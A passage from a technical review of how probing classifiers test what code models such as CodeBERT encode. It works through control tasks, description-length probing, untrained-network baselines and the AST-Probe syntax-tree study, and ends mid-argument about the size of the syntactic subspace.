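# How valid are probes of code models? Input encoding, hidden-layer extraction and the controls used to check them

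## What a probe of a code model measures, and where it can go wrong

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal vectors to test whether those vectors encode some property of the network's input. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method in language research back to about 2015. A few years later, researchers began applying it to code models, the networks that complete, summarize and write programs. Karmakar and Robbes (2021) ran the first dedicated study, *What do pre-trained code models know about code?* Since then, researchers have probed code models for syntax, data flow and program complexity, and *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) extends the method to models that work as coding agents. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) probe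 for whether a program is correct, because a reliable signal would let developers rank candidate programs without running tests.

The result of a probe is a number, usually an accuracy, and several choices go into it before anyone trains a classifier. Three lines of Python are enough to show them:

```
for element in l:
    if element > 0:
        c += 1
```

The snippet counts the positive numbers in a list `l`. Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, use it as their running example.

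### The snippet as a tree and as a graph

As text, the snippet consists of 13 code tokens: `for`, `element`, `in`, `l`, the colon and so on. A parser turns them into an abstract syntax tree (AST), whose inner nodes are grammatical units and whose leaves, in the version used here, are the code tokens themselves. Slightly simplified, the tree looks like this:

```
for statement
├─ for  element  in  l  :
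└─ block
   └─ if statement
      ├─ if
      ├─ comparison
      │  └─ element  >  0
      ├─ :
      └─ block
         └─ assignment
            └─ c  +=  1
```

Distance in the tree differs from distance in the text. The words `if` and `element` are adjacent on the second line, but the path between them in the tree has three steps: up to the if statement, down to the comparison, and down to `element`. If the line were just `if element:`, the path would have two steps. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024) uses differences of this kind to test whether a model's vectors separate one construction from another.

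A control-flow graph (CFG) shows the order in which the parts of a program can run. The snippet's CFG has four nodes: the loop header, which fetches the next element; the comparison; the increment of `c`; and the exit. Five arrows connect them. The header leads to the comparison or, when no elements are left, to the exit. The comparison leads to the increment or straight back to the header, and the increment leads back to the header. Cyclomatic complexity, a standard measure computed from this graph, counts the linearly independent paths through the program. For a single connected graph, it equals arrows minus nodes plus two, which here is 5 − 4 + 2 = 3. This number will be the property to probe for.

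### From text to an accuracy

Most code models receive text rather than the tree or the graph. A tokenizer cuts this text into subtokens, the pieces of text in the model's vocabulary. It often keeps common words whole but tends to split compound names. *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (Troshin and Chirkova, 2022) gives the example of `getStatus`, which becomes `get` and `Status`.

The model assigns each subtoken a starting vector that also encodes its position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors one layer at a time:

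Hˡ = Transformerₗ(Hˡ⁻¹)

H⁰ is the list of starting vectors, one for each subtoken, and Hˡ is the list after layer l. Each vector is a hidden state. CodeBERT, an early and much-probed code model, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. The three-line snippet produces 13 vectors at each of 13 levels (the starting vectors and 12 layers), assuming that each code token is a single subtoken and ignoring the special markers the model adds. That makes 169 hidden states, or about 130,000 numbers.

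The type of model limits what a hidden state can contain. In an encoder such as CodeBERT, the hidden state at each position depends on the whole input. In a decoder, the type behind most current coding assistants, it depends only on that position and earlier ones, so the hidden state at the first `element` can contain at most a prediction of the `if` on the next line.

A probe usually takes one vector per example, so the researcher has to reduce the 169 vectors to one, a step called extraction. For properties of a whole program, Troshin and Chirkova average the hidden states of all subtokens at a given layer. *INSPECT* (Karmakar and Robbes, 2023), a larger follow-up to their first study, instead uses the hidden state of a summary token, which in many encoders is a marker at the start of the input. With decoders, researchers often use the last token, since only its hidden state can draw on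 the whole program.

Call the extracted vector h. A linear probe, in the form that Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave it, computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

W is a matrix with one row for each class, b holds one offset for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the classes are the complexity values 0 to 9, W and b together contain 7,690 adjustable numbers, compared with CodeBERT's 125 million weights. The correct label for the snippet is 3, so training adjusts W and b to raise the probability of class 3 for this vector. It does the same for the correct class of every other program in the training set.

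Karmakar and Robbes made this measurement in their 2023 study on 10,000 Java methods, 1,000 in each class. They used 60% of the methods to train the probe, 20% to tune it and 20% to test it. The probe of CodeBERT's best layer was 39.5% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing.

The network stays frozen, meaning its weights do not change, while the probe is trained. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system, and a thermometer should not change the temperature it measures. If the training signal flowed back into the network, the network would adapt to the labels, and a high score would show only that the network can learn cyclomatic complexity. Training a linear probe on a frozen network is also a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and two researchers with the same vectors and labels should get nearly the same probe.

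A linear probe's score measures how accessible information is to a simple classifier, not how much information a layer contains. A program's text already determines its syntax tree and complexity, since ordinary software can compute both. As Alain and Bengio point out, a layer also cannot add information about the input that the previous layer lacked. Yet a probe often does better on a later layer than on an earlier one, because the later layer has arranged the information so that a weighted sum can extract it.

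### What a high score may support

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from good probe results. Belinkov observes that they have written about the quality, readability or usability of a representation, often without defining these words. At least three claims should be kept separate: that the property can be decoded from the representation, that the network learned it, and that the network uses it.

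Calling a property decodable means only that a probe can predict it from the hidden states of programs outside the probe's training set. The 39.5% score is modest evidence that cyclomatic complexity is decodable. By contrast, linear probes for 24 grammatical concepts in *What, Where, and How* (2026) score between 97.6% and 99.7% at every one of the 28 layers of a Qwen model. However, each of those concepts has its own keyword, so a probe may be able to reach these scores by detecting the keyword rather than the construction.

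Even a perfect score can leave it unclear which properties a probe tracks. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) makes this argument, which can be adapted to code. Let T be 1 if a program contains a loop and 0 if it does not, and let N be 1 if the program is long and 0 if it is short. Suppose one probe outputs T and another outputs T + 0.5N. The second probe scores programs with a loop at 1 or 1.5 and those without at 0 or 0.5, so both probes separate the two groups without error. But making a short program long without adding a loop changes only the second probe's output. Klein's experiments used reviews and biographies, not code. When the training data tied the target to an unwanted property, equally accurate probes differed in how far their scores moved after an edit to that property, by up to several-fold in three of four settings.

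Showing that a network learned a property requires a comparison, because a probe can succeed on vectors that owe little or nothing to the relevant training. Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of an untrained network cut a probe's error on images of handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. Code models can be compared with BERT, which was trained on English text. In the 2021 study by Karmakar and Robbes, the probe had to assign one of 20 types of AST node, with a chance level of 5%. BERT scored 89.9%, the best of three code models scored 92.55%, and the other two scored slightly below BERT. The results were similar on the complexity task from the 2023 study, where BERT scored 34.6% and CodeBERT scored 39.5%. Most of the improvement over chance therefore requires no training on code, which readers couldn't tell from the code model's accuracy alone.

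The strongest claim is that the network uses the property to produce its output, but the procedure above doesn't test this. The probe and the network are trained separately, and Belinkov stresses that the probe's accuracy shows a correlation between hidden states and labels. A model may continue the snippet with a `return` statement without using the fact that the snippet's complexity is 3, even if a probe can easily recover that number. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) notes that an outside classifier may decode an answer from a hidden state at some layer while it remains unknown whether the model's own remaining layers can do so.

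### Four places where distortion can enter

The researcher's choices at four points in the snippet walkthrough can each raise or lower the probe's score without changing the network.

Input encoding is the form in which the model receives the program. Karmakar and Robbes strip tabs and line breaks from their Java methods, but the braces still mark each block. Doing the same to Python would erase the indentation that shows whether a line after `c += 1` belongs to the `if`, the loop or neither.

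The target encoding is the set of numbers or labels that represents the property. In *DeepCodeProbe*, a study of small models, Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024) warn that one existing numerical encoding of syntax trees could require a probe to predict more than 4,000 values from only 128 input values, which would make the probe extremely sensitive to noise.

Extraction determines which layer, token position or average the probe receives. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares probes of code correctness at four token positions in a model's response, because each captures a different stage of writing the program. The positions are the first token of the response, the first and last tokens of the code, and the last token of the response.

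The probe itself can also learn the task, and researchers may then credit the network with what the probe learned. Some studies therefore add control tasks with random labels. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) consider the possibility that hidden states record only the program's text, and that the probe, which trains on the correct answers, learns to work out what the program does.

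A poor target encoding may hide a property that the model represents well, and a powerful probe may appear to find one that the model doesn't represent. These problems can also combine. If a researcher defines complexity as a number to estimate rather than a class to predict exactly, a probe may score well by picking up only the length of the program. Karmakar and Robbes chose classes partly for this reason.

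### Four views on what makes a result trustworthy

Hernández López and colleagues, like Troshin and Chirkova, keep the probe simple and trust its score to the extent that it beats a suitable baseline, such as an untrained network or a count of tokens. Majdinasab and colleagues want researchers to check first that the numbers representing a program preserve its structure and suit the size of the model. Anand and colleagues object that earlier probes assumed a linear encoding without testing it. They examine how the hidden states cluster in space, without training a classifier. Jin and Rinard change the meaning of a programming language's operations, train a new probe on the old hidden states, and treat a drop in accuracy as evidence that the network represents the original meaning.

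## The case for simple probes checked against baselines

Researchers who trust simple probes require the probe to be too weak to compute the property from the program's text by itself, and to score higher on the network's hidden states than on vectors that contain nothing the network learned. If both conditions hold, the best explanation is that training put the information into the hidden states in an accessible form. For example, a linear probe of the three-line snippet's complexity can only add up 768 weighted numbers, so any parsing of the program or tracing of its paths must have happened in the network.

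Neither condition is safe to assume, though. The cyclomatic complexity of a single method is roughly the number of branching keywords plus one (`for` and `if` give 3 in the snippet), so a weighted sum could get close to it even if the hidden state recorded only which keywords occur. Most of the tests for these conditions come from research on English text.

### Random labels as a test of the probe

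Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a probe can learn by itself. They start from an ordinary task, such as assigning each word one of 45 parts of speech. For each distinct word v they then draw a random label C(v) and keep it for every occurrence of that word. The resulting control task maps a sentence of T words to

f_control(x₁, …, x_T) = (C(x₁), …, C(x_T))

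In the snippet, both occurrences of `element` would get the same meaningless label, as would every `element` in every other program. A probe can succeed only by recognizing the token and memorizing its label, and it can't beat chance on tokens missing from its training data. The gap between the two tasks gives the measure:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang probed the first contextual layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes of different sizes.

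| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 21 on the random one. Its score of 97.3% is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably help.

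Simple probes can be less accurate, however. In finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, the large probe scored 92.3% and the simplest one 89.0%. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the simple probe cannot extract some syntactic information, and accept that a researcher may prefer the larger probe for this task.

The control task also doesn't fully isolate the probe's own ability to memorize, because hidden states usually encode which word they belong to. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that replaces the classifier with a prompt and still scores 74.48% on random labels. It had the lowest selectivity of the methods tested, although another experiment in the same paper suggested the opposite.

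High selectivity can also mislead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats it as a sign that the representation encodes the property, which seems too generous for code. A probe that detects loops by the keyword `for` needs to learn only that keyword, while the control task requires it to memorize labels for thousands of identifiers. The probe would score as highly selective even though it had only detected a keyword.

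Researchers can design random labels around a shortcut they suspect a probe is using. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning succeeds. Hidden states from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the position. One control therefore gives all hidden states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control. The average margins were 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

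### Counting the effort in bits

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov (2020) measure that effort in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* by treating probing as a problem of sending messages.

Suppose Alice has the hidden states and their labels, while Bob has only the hidden states. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, she needs log₂K bits per label, where K is the number of classes. The complexity task of Karmakar and Robbes has ten classes and 6,000 methods in its training set, so sending all the labels would take about 19,900 bits.

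A probe makes the message shorter. If Alice and Bob both have one that gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, that label costs 1 bit; at a probability of 0.9 it costs 0.15 bits. The total is

L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a hidden state and yᵢ its label. This sum is also the loss that a probe minimizes in training. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, and leaving out the cost of sending it would make a giant lookup table look free.

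Voita and Titov include this cost in two ways. Their online code never sends the probe at all:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. In the complexity task, that is 6 labels for about 20 bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe, from the same random seed, on those 6 examples.
3. Alice uses this probe to send the labels up to the 0.2% mark, and both retrain on everything sent so far.
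4. They continue with larger and larger blocks, until a probe trained on half the data helps to send the other half.

If t₁, t₂, … t_S are the points at which the blocks end, the total length is

L_online = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples and i runs from 1 to S − 1. A probe that learns the rule from a few examples saves bits on nearly every block. One that has to memorize keeps paying.

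The other method, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly:

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and E is the expectation over weights drawn from β. The first term grows as training moves the weights away from α and narrows their range. A weight that can vary without harming the predictions adds little to this term.

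Both codes separated real labels from random ones where accuracy failed to. On ELMo's plain word vectors, a large probe scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random labels, so it appeared to do better on the meaningless task. The online code needed 173,000 bits for the real labels and 302,000 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs on these vectors, accuracy ranked the random task above the real one eight times, and description length never did. A researcher who measures description length therefore has less need to decide in advance how simple a probe should be.

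### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, attack the premise that probes find out how much information a network has encoded. They define that amount as mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property T, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the hidden state R. The network computes R from the text alone, so R can't add information about T, just as Alain and Bengio noted that a layer can't add information that the previous layer lacked. If different texts also give different hidden states, as they almost always will, no information is lost, and the hidden states hold exactly as much information about T as the text does.

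The conclusion is clearest for labels that the code itself determines. With ten equally common complexity classes, H(T) is 3.32 bits, and the text removes all of that uncertainty. The hidden states of CodeBERT, BERT and a network with random weights also remove all of it as long as the whole method fits into the input, so all three score the same on this measure.

Pimentel and colleagues also reject the preference for simple probes. A probe's loss gives a lower bound on mutual information, so the best-performing probe gives the best estimate, however large it is. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds the information in the hidden states. They also don't think memorization should be penalized, since knowing a language involves a lot of it. They point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table of each word's label, with the most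 common label used for new words.

Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show a limit to this definition's usefulness. In theory, BERT's hidden states can't hold less information about a word's part of speech than a fixed vector for the word does. Yet in six of eleven languages the estimate was lower for BERT than for fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, because the probes could not extract everything from a finite training set. They take this as a reason to study ease of extraction instead, which they say still needed a rigorous definition.

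Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply with such a definition. An encrypted document and its plain version have the same mutual information with the document's topic, they note, but only the plain version is of any use to a reader without the key. Mutual information ignores this difference because it allows unlimited computation. Their alternative, usable information, allows only functions from a chosen family V, such as linear probes:

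I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T | R) is the lowest average loss that any function in V can achieve with access to R, and H_V(T) is the lowest average loss without R. Under this definition, a network can create usable information by rearranging what the text already contains.

This reply succeeds, but only for a narrower claim, and it makes the choice of probe family a hypothesis about how the network stores the property. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately don't say which family is correct, and researchers who use description length still have to choose one.

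The same paper repairs a flaw in how researchers subtract baselines. Suppose that a hidden state keeps only what the context reveals about a token and drops what the token alone reveals. It might then score below a plain token vector, and subtraction would suggest that the network had learned nothing. Conditional probing gives the probe both vectors:

gain = score([B; R]) − score([B; 0])

B is the baseline vector, R is the hidden state, and 0 is a vector of zeros that fills the empty position. With ordinary subtraction, ELMo's two contextual layers added 0.20 and 0.16 bits of information about parts of speech. With conditional probing, they added 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so about half of the apparent decline from the first layer to the second came from losing information that the word vectors already supplied.

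### What an untrained network lets a probe decode

To test the second condition, researchers need vectors from an untrained network. They replace the trained network's weights with random ones and keep the architecture, input, extraction method and probe the same. A reliable difference in probe scores between the two networks then comes from training.

This baseline can score above chance because an untrained network still gives every `if` the same starting vector, and its layers still mix each token's vector with those of other tokens. A probe can learn to detect the trace that `if` leaves in those other vectors. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found an effect of this kind when searching three language models for readable features. The trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84 and their random versions between 0.60 and 0.68, where chance is 0.50. The paper attributes the random versions'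 above-chance scores to similarities between input vectors that survive random processing.

Training sometimes adds almost nothing to a probe's score. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules, and an untrained copy, on 32,054 molecules. The trained network's score was at most 0.036 higher on any property, and for drug-likeness the scores were 0.586 and 0.581. Only the trained network can produce useful molecules, so these probes missed whatever training had achieved. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026), probes of an untrained transformer explained 21.5% of the variance in mathematical properties that the trained models had not been trained to predict. Probes of the trained models explained between 20.7% and 30.8%, depending on how many other properties those models had been trained on.

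A single random network may be lucky or unlucky. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent social emotions in a dead fish, therefore compares the trained network with many random ones:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random versions of BERT to compare against, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. Every layer of the trained BERT did better than guessing at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, but none differed significantly from the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random versions. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, because much of it is already accessible in the token vectors.

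The conclusions a random baseline supports depend on which parts of the model are randomized. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above them, so their comparison isolates what those layers learned about context. A part-of-speech probe reached 91.3% accuracy on the word vectors alone, 95.7% on the first random layer and 97.8% on the first trained layer. Mixing in context with random weights therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. The advantage of training is clearer in code length, since the online code was a third shorter for the trained layer than for the random one. Across seven tasks, two layers and both types of code, the trained model had the shorter code in 27 of 28 comparisons.

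An untrained network and a control task can also each correct a misleading result from the other. Hewitt and Liang found that probes scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network running on the same word vectors, but selectivity was 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network. The probe of the untrained network apparently relied more on recognizing individual words, while the probe of ELMo relied more on something learned in training. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) counts decodable information as emergent only if the trained network also beats a random one of the same architecture.

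### The first probes of code models

Most of these checks existed when Karmakar and Robbes brought probing to code in 2021. They trained linear probes on every layer of three code models and BERT, using 10,000 Java examples for each task. The four tasks were tagging syntax-tree nodes, predicting complexity, placing a method in one of five length ranges, and detecting misspelled data types, such as `flaot` for `float`. GraphCodeBERT had the most code-specific training of these models because it also learned from data flow, which links the places where a program sets a variable to the places where it uses it.

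| Task | Chance | BERT | CodeBERT | CodeBERTa | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 | 76.05 | 68.15 | 70.35 | 71.10 |
| Syntax-tree node | 5 | 89.90 | 89.45 | 92.55 | 85.50 |
| Complexity | 10 | 42.65 | 41.40 | 40.80 | 46.70 |
| Misspelled type | 50 | 86.85 | 93.85 | 90.10 | 97.20 |

BERT came first on the length task and second on two others. The misspelled-types task was the only one on which all three code models beat it. That task also gave the best evidence that training on code matters, because a probe of GraphCodeBERT did better with 100 examples than a probe of BERT did with 10,000. Karmakar and Robbes saw no such pattern on the node and complexity tasks. They did not compute description lengths, but the online code gives shorter ones to probes that learn from fewer examples.

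Their 2023 study, INSPECT, extended the comparison to 15 tasks and eight code models. Nine tasks concern individual tokens, length or deliberately damaged code, and six require counts or other measures of a method's structure. The scores below are for each model's best layer.

| Task | Chance | BERT | Best code model | Code models above BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of keyword or symbol | 10 | 54.0 | 79.2 | 8 of 8 |
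| Kind of identifier | 25 | 67.8 | 79.5 | 8 |
| Length | 20 | 81.3 | 88.5 | 6 |
| Misspelled type | 50 | 89.9 | 95.9 | 5 |
| Assignment in place of comparison | 50 | 65.3 | 83.5 | 6 |
| Two neighbouring tokens swapped | 50 | 51.4 | 71.2 | 7 |
| Wrong identifier | 50 | 54.6 | 71.0 | 6 |
| Wrong keyword, any kind | 50 | 62.4 | 64.3 | 2 |
| Wrong keyword, same kind | 50 | 61.5 | 65.0 | 3 |
| Distinct operators | 10 | 20.4 | 24.0 | 4 |
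| Distinct variables | 10 | 22.5 | 33.7 | 5 |
| Control structures | 10 | 31.8 | 39.5 | 3 |
| Deepest indentation | 20 | 59.5 | 64.7 | 2 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 10 | 34.6 | 39.5 | 2 |
| Possible execution paths | 10 | 29.0 | 35.4 | 6 |

CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT each beat BERT on 14 of the 15 tasks. The other code models beat it less consistently, and three of them ranked below BERT overall. Karmakar and Robbes also tried two decoders but left them out after they scored very low. They suspected that factors other than missing knowledge contributed to the low scores.

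Both studies used a linear probe, balanced classes and two reference points, chance and BERT. Neither reports an untrained network, a control task or a description length. However, one INSPECT task, classifying keywords and symbols by kind, guards against memorization by using different tokens for training and testing. For example, the probe might train on `int` and `double` and be tested on `float`, so memorizing a label for each token could not help. BERT trailed the best code model by 25 points on this task, the widest gap in the study. In the 2021 node task, which did not separate tokens this way, the gap was under 3 points. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that memorizing tokens helped BERT score close to the best code model in 2021.

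Karmakar and Robbes think it more likely that the code models had learned less about structure than expected, and they don't conclude that BERT understands code. They also found that probes were much better at recognizing methods with a count of zero than at telling the other counts apart. Two other explanations fit the scores. Training on English may teach a network general skills, such as keeping track of repeated words, that carry over to code. Or the architecture may make the property partly accessible before any training, as it did for molecules and parts of speech.

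Probing an untrained BERT would help separate these explanations. If it scored close to 34.6% on complexity, English training would have contributed little, and most of the margin over chance, even for CodeBERT's 39.5%, would come from the architecture and the input. If it scored close to 10%, BERT's result would reflect real transfer from English to code. Hernández López and colleagues included an untrained network in their 2022 study, in which the probe had to recover the whole syntax tree.

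## Recovering a whole syntax tree from hidden states

Each of Karmakar and Robbes's probes predicts a single label. Hernández López and colleagues set a harder task, in which the probe receives one vector for each code token and has to rebuild the program's entire AST, including the grammatical units that never appear in the text. A probe can output only numbers, so they needed a way to convert a tree to numbers and back without loss. They adapted an encoding that *Straight to the Tree* (Shen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) used for parsing English.

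### A tree as three vectors

The worked example in *AST-Probe* is a block with four leaves: an assignment and a `break`.

```
block
├─ expression statement
│  └─ assignment
│     └─ selected  =  element
└─ break statement
   └─ break
```

The encoding first turns this into a binary tree, in which every inner node has exactly two children. Three rules are enough:

- If a node's only child is another inner node, the two merge. The expression statement and the assignment become one node with both names.
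- If a node has more than two children, an extra node labelled ∅ groups some of them. The assignment keeps `selected` as its left child, and a ∅ node holds `=` and `element`.
- If a node leads only to a single leaf, the leaf takes over its name as a label. The break statement disappears, and `break` carries its name.

```
block                                (height 3)
├─ expression statement–assignment   (height 2)
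│  ├─ selected
│  └─ ∅                              (height 1)
│     ├─ =
│     └─ element
└─ break  [label: break statement]
```

Now take each pair of neighbouring tokens and find the lowest node that contains both. The vector d lists the heights of these nodes and c lists their labels. The vector u has one entry per token, for the labels that leaves have taken over:

d = (2, 1, 3)

c = (expression statement–assignment, ∅, block)

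u = (∅, ∅, ∅, break statement)

Rebuilding the tree starts with cutting the token sequence at the largest value in d. Here that value is 3, between `element` and `break`, and c gives the name of the node above the cut, block. The left part has the values 2 and 1, so the next cut separates `selected` from `=` and `element`, and the last cut separates those two. Removing the ∅ node gives the assignment its three children again, and splitting the merged names restores the remaining nodes.

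Only the ranking of the values in d matters, so a probe doesn't have to predict exact heights. For example, the vector (5, 0.2, 9) gives the same tree as (2, 1, 3). The encoding can also support accurate parsing. Shen and colleagues trained a full neural parser to predict it and reached an F1 score of 91.8 out of 100 on a standard English test.

### How the probe predicts the vectors

Hernández López and colleagues average the hidden states of each code token's subtokens at the chosen layer. This gives one vector hᵢ of 768 numbers for each code token. A matrix B then projects it onto a smaller space of m dimensions:

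sᵢ = B hᵢ

The rows of B have length one and are perpendicular to each other. They span what the paper calls the syntactic subspace, a part of the representation that is supposed to hold the information about the tree. All three predictions use only the projected vectors:

- d̂ᵢ = ‖sᵢ₋₁ − sᵢ‖², the squared distance between neighbouring tokens
- ĉᵢ = the label k with the largest dot product (sᵢ₋₁ − sᵢ) · v_k
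- ûᵢ = the label k with the largest dot product sᵢ · w_k

The probe learns B, one vector v_k for each label in c, and one vector w_k for each label in u. In the example, a good B places `element` close to `=` and far from `break`.

Training minimizes a sum of four terms:

L = L_d + L_c + L_u + λ‖BBᵀ − I‖²

L_d = Σ max(0, 1 − sign(aᵢ − aⱼ)(d̂ᵢ − d̂ⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

Here aᵢ is the true height. A pair of gaps adds nothing to L_d when the probe orders them correctly with a margin of at least 1. If the probe predicted distances of 4, 3.5 and 6 for the example, the tree would be correct, but L_d would still be 0.5 because the first two values differ by only 0.5. L_c and L_u are the usual classification losses, computed from a softmax over the dot products. The last term is zero when the rows of B are perpendicular and have length one (I is the identity matrix), and λ is set to 5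 to enforce this constraint during training.

With m = 128, B has 98,304 adjustable numbers, and each label adds another 128. This probe is over ten times the size of the linear complexity probe described earlier, but it still has no hidden layer and can only compute weighted sums, distances and dot products.

### The test against untrained layers

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) recovered a simpler kind of tree from models of English. They checked that their probe couldn't just "learn to parse" on top of any informative vectors. Hernández López and colleagues repeat this check for code with two baselines: CodeBERT's starting vectors alone, and those vectors passed through 12 layers with random weights.

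For each of three languages, they trained the probe on 20,000 code samples and tested it on 4,000. They counted a predicted node as correct if its name, first token and last token all matched a node in the real tree. Suppose the probe labels the assignment in the four-leaf example as an augmented assignment (the kind written with `+=`) and misses the break statement. Two of its three predicted nodes are correct, and the real tree has four, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4 and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.57.

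| Model | Best layer (Python) | Python F1 | JavaScript F1 | Go F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, starting vectors only | – | 0.357 | 0.366 | 0.459 |
| CodeBERT, random layers | 10 of 12 | 0.371 | 0.364 | 0.469 |
| CodeBERT | 5 of 12 | 0.751 | 0.719 | 0.813 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 4 of 12 | 0.755 | 0.720 | 0.822 |
| CodeT5 (encoder) | 7 of 12 | 0.702 | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| CodeBERTa | 4 of 6 | 0.668 | 0.646 | 0.785 |
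| RoBERTa, trained on English text | 5 of 12 | 0.684 | 0.658 | 0.765 |

The large gap between the trained and random layers in every language is the best evidence in the paper. On Python, random layers improve on the starting vectors' score by only 0.014, while CodeBERT's trained layers improve on it by 0.394. For parts of speech in English, by contrast, random mixing accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement in Voita and Titov's figures. Recovering a syntax tree evidently requires more specific use of context than identifying a part of speech.

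The complexity probes of Karmakar and Robbes left open whether English models' scores on code come from training or from architecture. Here they come mostly from training. RoBERTa achieves 82% to 86% of CodeBERT's improvement over the random layers, and it beats CodeBERTa on two of the three languages. Learning English apparently gives a network ways of tracking nested structure that also work on programs. A high F1 score is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned the grammar of Python in particular.

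In every model, F1 peaks at an intermediate layer and falls towards the last one. The paper's description of the best layers as "middle layers" fits the 12-layer models well, but the best of CodeBERTa's six layers are the fourth and fifth.

### What the baselines leave open

The random network keeps its trained starting vectors, as does the random version of ELMo in Voita and Titov's study. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the baseline's 0.357 comes from training those vectors and how much the probe could achieve with arbitrary vectors that only identify each token. Some of the tree can be recovered from token identity alone. For example, `break` always forms a break statement, and that node counts towards F1 like any other.

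Hernández López and colleagues also run no control task. Their baselines make this less of a problem, because a probe that memorizes a label for each token can also do so from the starting vectors. But trained layers may still make neighbouring tokens easier to identify. The probe could then memorize combinations of tokens, and its accuracy would be wrongly attributed to what the network has learned about syntax.

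*Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020), the source of the constraint on B, trained probes of BERT to reproduce randomly generated trees over English sentences. It measured the correlation between predicted and actual values on the training data, where memorization would show. For distances between words, the correlation was 0.242 without the constraint and 0.220 with it, and for depths it fell from 0.206 to 0.136. Both versions scored above 0.84 on real grammatical trees. A constrained projection therefore seems to have little capacity to memorize structure, although these probes predicted no labels, which are much of what *AST-Probe* predicts.

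A baseline that ignores the network would also have been useful, because syntax trees of code tend to nest to the right. In the three-line snippet, every inner node except the comparison ends at the last token. A tree built by cutting off one token at a time from the left would therefore contain the correct span for five of the six inner nodes. Longer functions are less regular, because a block with several statements contains nodes that end before the block does.

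Hewitt and Manning included this kind of baseline for English. Joining each word to the next one recovered 48.9% of the links in the real trees, far more than the 26.8% their probe recovered from ELMo's plain word vectors. If code behaves similarly, the table above may be missing the strongest simple baseline. That baseline would have to score very high to undermine the comparison with random layers, but it would better show how much of an F1 of 0.75 is hard to achieve.

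### How large is the syntactic subspace?

Hernández López and colleagues then vary m, the number of dimensions that B keeps, from 8 to 512 in powers of two. For all models and languages, F1 rises until m reaches 64 or 128 and then falls. They conclude that the models store syntax compactly, in 8.3% to 16.7% of their 768 dimensions.

The rise supports part of this. A subspace of about 100 dimensions is enough for the probe to do as well as it ever does. The fall is a different matter, because the constraint on B would produce it even in a network that spreads syntax widely. The rows of B have length one, so B can drop dimensions but can't shrink the ones it keeps. At m = 768 it can't drop anything either, and all it can do is rotate the space. Rotation leaves distances unchanged:

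‖B hᵢ₋₁ − B hᵢ‖² = ‖hᵢ₋₁ − hᵢ‖²

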